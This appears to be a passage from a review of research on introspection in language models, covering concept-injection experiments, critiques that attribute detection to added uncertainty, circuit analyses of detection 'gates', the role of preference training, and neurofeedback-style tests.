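The two results conflict less than they appear to. The failed attempt injected concepts at layers 70 to 100. Lederman and Mahowald found that Llama detected injections most often at layer 30 and named the concept correctly only 0.7% of the time at layer 80, its worst layer. If the true success rate were 0.7%, 400 trials would produce no successes about 6% of the time. *LLM introspection research is missing Nisbett and Wilson's* notes that the attempt also used only two concepts and a numerically compressed version of the model. The attempt does show that a researcher can easily miss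 the effect by choosing the wrong layer, and that two thirds of the way through the network is not the best place to inject a concept in every model.

### Whether injection only makes a model less certain

*Introspection or entropy?* offers a simpler explanation for why models say yes when asked whether they notice an injected pattern. It proposes that injecting any pattern disturbs the model's processing and makes it less sure of its answers, so a model that would otherwise have firmly said no sometimes says yes. On this account, the pattern then makes the name of the concept it represents more likely, so the model names the concept correctly without having detected anything.

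Before a model chooses a word, it gives every possible word a score, called a logit. If only "yes" and "no" are possible, the probability of yes depends on the difference, *g*, between their scores:

*P*(yes) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*g*))

Suppose *g* is −6 for the question about injected thoughts and −20 for "Is the Earth flat?", and an injection divides both by four.

| Question | *g* before | *P*(yes) before | *g* after | *P*(yes) after |
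|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | −6 | 0.2% | −1.5 | 18% |
| Is the Earth flat? | −20 | almost 0 | −5 | 0.7% |

A researcher who counted answers would find that the model detected about a fifth of the injections and hardly ever called the Earth flat. This would look like introspection, even though the injection had affected the model in the same way on both questions. Lindsey's control questions can't rule this out, because they were scored by counting answers.

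The critique therefore measures the scores directly, in 14 open models with 50 concepts. On average, injection moved the score difference towards yes by almost exactly as much for factual questions as for the question about injected thoughts. The difference between the two shifts was 0.013, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.138 to 0.163. The shift was larger when the model's original no was firmer. When the questions were reversed so that the right answer without injection was yes, injection generally weakened firm yeses too, as the explanation predicts, although some models behaved differently.

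The models differ widely around this average. For one small Qwen model the shift was 4.14 greater for the question about injected thoughts, and for a larger one it was 2.83 smaller. An average near zero therefore doesn't show that the small model can't detect injected thoughts. The measure can also miss detection, because an answer that starts as a very firm no has more room to shift. In the table above, the score moves by 15 for the question about the flat Earth and by only 4.5 for the one about the injected thought. Some real detection could raise the second number a good deal without showing up in the comparison.

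Growing uncertainty also doesn't seem to explain every claim of detection. It can weaken a model's preference for no over yes, but it can't make yes more likely than no. Yet Lindsey's published examples show Opus 4.1 reporting injected thoughts when it always chose its most likely next word, and at Qwen's best layer slightly more than half of the coherent answers claimed detection. This evidence isn't conclusive, because open-ended answers don't always begin with yes or no.

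In a second test in the critique, models were asked about one concept while a different one was injected. If "masquerades" is injected, for example, a model that can read its own thoughts should answer no when asked whether it detects a thought about oceans. None of the 14 models reliably distinguished the injected concept from the wrong one. The critique takes this as evidence that the models don't represent their states at all, but a model that detects a disturbance without identifying its content would give the same answers. The result therefore supports Lederman and Mahowald's view as much as the view that models detect nothing.

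The critique didn't test any Claude models. In the comments on *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B*, two people agreed that finding out whether the critique's explanation applies to Claude would require running the test on Claude, which only Anthropic could do.

### Stopping the injection before the answer

One of the researchers on *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek et al., 2026) replied that the critique had studied a different experiment. The critique leaves the injection running while the model answers, which adds noise and directly makes the model more likely to name the concept. *Latent Introspection* injects the concept only during an earlier part of the conversation and stops before the model answers, so the model can learn about the injection only from the stored results of its earlier processing.

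The main model tested with this design was a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. At first it reported almost no injections, although its middle layers contained a signal favouring the answer "yes", which later layers suppressed. When the prompt included accurate information about how such introspection could work, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%. The stored results also helped the model pick the injected concept from a list.

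This answers the objection about noise and makes direct promotion of a word a less likely explanation. Lederman and Mahowald object that information can persist without the model recognising it as its own thought. Someone who reads the word "bread" may later pick it from a list because it seems familiar, without remembering that they thought about bread. To know that they had, they would have to connect the familiarity with their earlier thoughts.

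Victor Godet, who had raised his own doubts about yes answers, devised a test that doesn't rely on them. According to a comment on *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs*, the researcher injects a concept into one of five sentences and asks the model which one. A general tendency to say yes doesn't help, and a guess is right only 20% of the time. Models did better than that, and larger models did better than smaller ones. To succeed, a model has to keep some record of where the disturbance was, but it doesn't have to know what the disturbance was about, or whether it came from the text or from its own processing.

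### How the network detects an injection

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network that detect injected concepts. They worked mostly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62. The model detected about 39% of these injections and never reported an injection when there was none.

They used a tool that breaks a layer's activity into *features*, components that each tend to respond to something recognisable, such as geological terms. Two groups of features mattered:

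- *Gates*, mostly in layers 45 to 61, promote the answer "No". They are most active when nobody has injected anything.
- *Evidence carriers*, mostly just after the injection, become more active as the injection gets stronger. They suppress the gates.

If the carriers respond strongly enough, the gates shut down and the model stops defaulting to "No". Different concepts activate different carriers among hundreds of thousands, but the carriers all act on much the same gates. This would explain how a model can detect many kinds of disturbance without identifying which one occurred.

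When Macar and colleagues injected a concept but set 200 gates back to their normal activity, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they injected nothing but gave the gates the activity they would have had under injection, the model reported a thought in up to 25.1% of runs. Those reports were false, because the experimenters had produced the sign of a thought without the thought, as Lindsey did with the word "bread".

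Resetting the gates had much less effect on the model's ability to name the concept. When the researchers made the model begin its answer with "yes", its naming accuracy fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%. This is further evidence that detection and naming use different parts of the network.

For 23.3% of the tested pairs of easily detected concepts, the model detected both the difference between the two concepts' patterns and the reverse of that difference. This counts against the idea that some concepts' patterns just happen to resemble "yes", because reversing such a pattern should make the model less likely to report it. A gate that shuts down in response to a large change in either direction would produce this result.

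These findings are less decisive against the uncertainty explanation, because under that explanation an injection does roughly the same thing and weakens a default "No". Many of the gates respond to text in which someone answers a question negatively, so they may also help the model say no when asked whether the Earth is flat. If they do, the circuit shows specifically how injection makes a model less sure of saying no. The case for self-monitoring is much stronger if the gates respond mainly to questions about the model's own state. Resetting the same gates while the model answers both kinds of question could settle which is true.

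### Whether the ability is learned, latent or installed

Nobody trained Claude or Gemma to detect injected thoughts. A language model first learns to continue text, which produces a base model, and further training then turns it into an assistant. Lindsey found that base models gave many false alarms and reported an injected thought no more often when there was one than when there wasn't. Gemma's base model likewise claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of runs, whether or not one had been injected. Macar and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges mostly from the later training.

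To find the training stage responsible, the researchers used OLMo, a model whose developers have released a copy from each stage. Training the model to copy examples of good answers didn't produce the ability. It appeared after *direct preference optimisation*, in which a model sees pairs of answers and learns to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The researchers then ran this stage themselves in several ways, starting from the copy that had learned only from good answers.

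| Training | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Examples of preferred answers only | −13.5 points |
| Preferred and rejected answers compared | +14.4 points |
| Same pairs, with preferences shuffled | +0.6 points |
| Same pairs, with preferences reversed | −21.8 points |

Comparing better and worse answers therefore seems to matter, whatever their subject, since removing any one kind of training material left the ability intact. This training is close to learning from reward, though not quite the same, because the model learns from judgements about which of two answers is better. The result suggests that such training can produce a form of self-monitoring that no one rewarded.

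Training may contribute only modestly, however. The base model was as likely to report a thought as Gemma's finished version at its best setting, and its main fault was reporting thoughts that weren't there. Preference training taught the model to answer "No" reliably when nothing had been injected. Without that, a "Yes" after an injection would not show that the injection had changed the answer. The pattern in the main gate was also much weaker in the base model, so training seems to have strengthened the gates too, though Macar and colleagues did not find out how.

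A model doesn't use all of this ability in ordinary conversation, partly because training it to refuse certain requests also seems to make it less likely to report internal states. Macar and colleagues trained a single list of numbers to add to Gemma's internal state in every run, and left the rest of the network unchanged. On 100 concepts not used in this training, detection rose by about 75 percentage points with no false alarms. Such a small addition could hardly have created a detector, so it probably lowered the threshold for reporting a signal that was already there.

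In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained models to detect injections. They used 500 concepts, along with some runs with no injection, some with random noise, and some with a prompt suggesting the wrong concept. They then tested seven models on 121 new concepts.

| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Named the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
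| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the trained models gave a false alarm in the main test. They also named most of the concepts they detected, so a network can learn to report the content of a disturbance as well as its presence. Lederman and Mahowald tested models without such training, so their results don't set a limit on what models could learn.

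But the models had learned to recognise only one kind of intervention. Rivera and Africa also injected concept patterns that they had calculated in other ways. Detection stayed high when these patterns pointed in nearly the same direction as the ones used in training, and fell almost to zero when they didn't. Similarly, a person who learned to tell when a doctor was stimulating one particular nerve would not know their own thoughts any better as a result.

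Detection didn't help the models resist the injection either. When the researchers injected patterns that favoured a wrong answer to a factual question, the trained Gemma model gave that answer 39.6% of the time, compared with 14.1% before training. The agent that notices its craving for lemonade can use this knowledge to resist only if the knowledge affects how it chooses what to do next. In these models, the signal apparently affected little besides the report. The training also damaged other skills. Gemma's score on school mathematics problems, for example, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%.

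The untrained Gemma model already transformed injected patterns in a regular way as they passed through its layers, and training seems to have connected this process to a report. Preference training may do the same. On this reading, learning to predict text leaves a network with signals that differ when its state is unusual. Later training determines whether those signals affect what the network says about itself, and direct training can make the connection much stronger. This resembles Cleeremans's distinction between information *in* a system and information *for* the system.

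Injections don't occur in ordinary training, but a model may have learned to detect them through some other task. Lindsey speculates that the ability grew out of something useful, such as checking whether a word fits what came before. If so, the detector would be an ordinary learned part of the model that also responds when researchers interfere, and the model would not need a mechanism dedicated to introspection.

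### Representations that a model can put into words

A model could report its ordinary thoughts more easily if they were already in a form it could put into words. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues described verbalisable representations in language models that act like the workspace in global workspace theory. Such a workspace would help explain why a model can talk about some of its internal states and not others. For example, the two partial calculations that Claude uses to add numbers might never enter the workspace.

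Something can be available for speech without being represented as a thought. Sotala's robot could have said that it was raining without knowing that it had thought about rain. For a language model, the question is whether the workspace also contains information about its own recent contents. Lindsey's experiment with the supplied word suggests that models can use something like this information, at least to judge whether they meant what they said.

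### Changing a state without being told what it is

When Lindsey asked models to think about aquariums, the models could find the right state from the word itself. Aoki and colleagues tested whether models could control a state that nobody had named. They adapted neurofeedback, in which a person might watch a circle that grows when their brain activity matches a hidden target, and try to make it bigger. With practice, people can learn to do this without being told what the target is.

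Ji-An and colleagues had reported that language models could do something similar when writing new sentences to match labelled examples, but the models could again rely on what the examples were about. If the examples with one label were all about kindness, a model could write another sentence about kindness, and its internal state would change along with its words.

Aoki and colleagues removed this shortcut by making the model repeat one fixed sentence 50 times. After each repetition, a program measured how "positive" the model's internal state was and gave the model an unexplained score from 0 to 100. Positive states earned high scores in some runs, negative states earned them in others, and in a third group the scores were random. If the model could use the score to control its state, the state should have become more positive in the first kind of run and more negative in the second.

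Four open models tried this with sentences chosen for their sentiment, morality or truth. On sentiment, the models' states drifted towards the positive over the 50 turns in all three kinds of run, even when a negative state earned the higher score. Some differences between the conditions were statistically significant, but they were small and varied by model and set of sentences. Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models did not reliably control their states, which would have required privileged access to them.

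The test was demanding. In neurofeedback experiments, people's brain activity varies naturally, and they can learn from the variations that happen to earn a better score. These models always chose their most likely next word, so their state varied only as the conversation grew longer. The program that measured their states was also right only 73.1% of the time on average, so the score was noisy. A model might monitor its states fairly well and still fail to work out from 50 such scores which states to change.

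Cortese and colleagues' gamblers learned to use a hidden brain state over several sessions, during which reward could gradually change their brains. In Aoki and colleagues' experiment, the models received the scores only as text, and nothing changed the networks' connections. A fairer comparison would train a model with the score as a reward, then ask it what it had learned to do.
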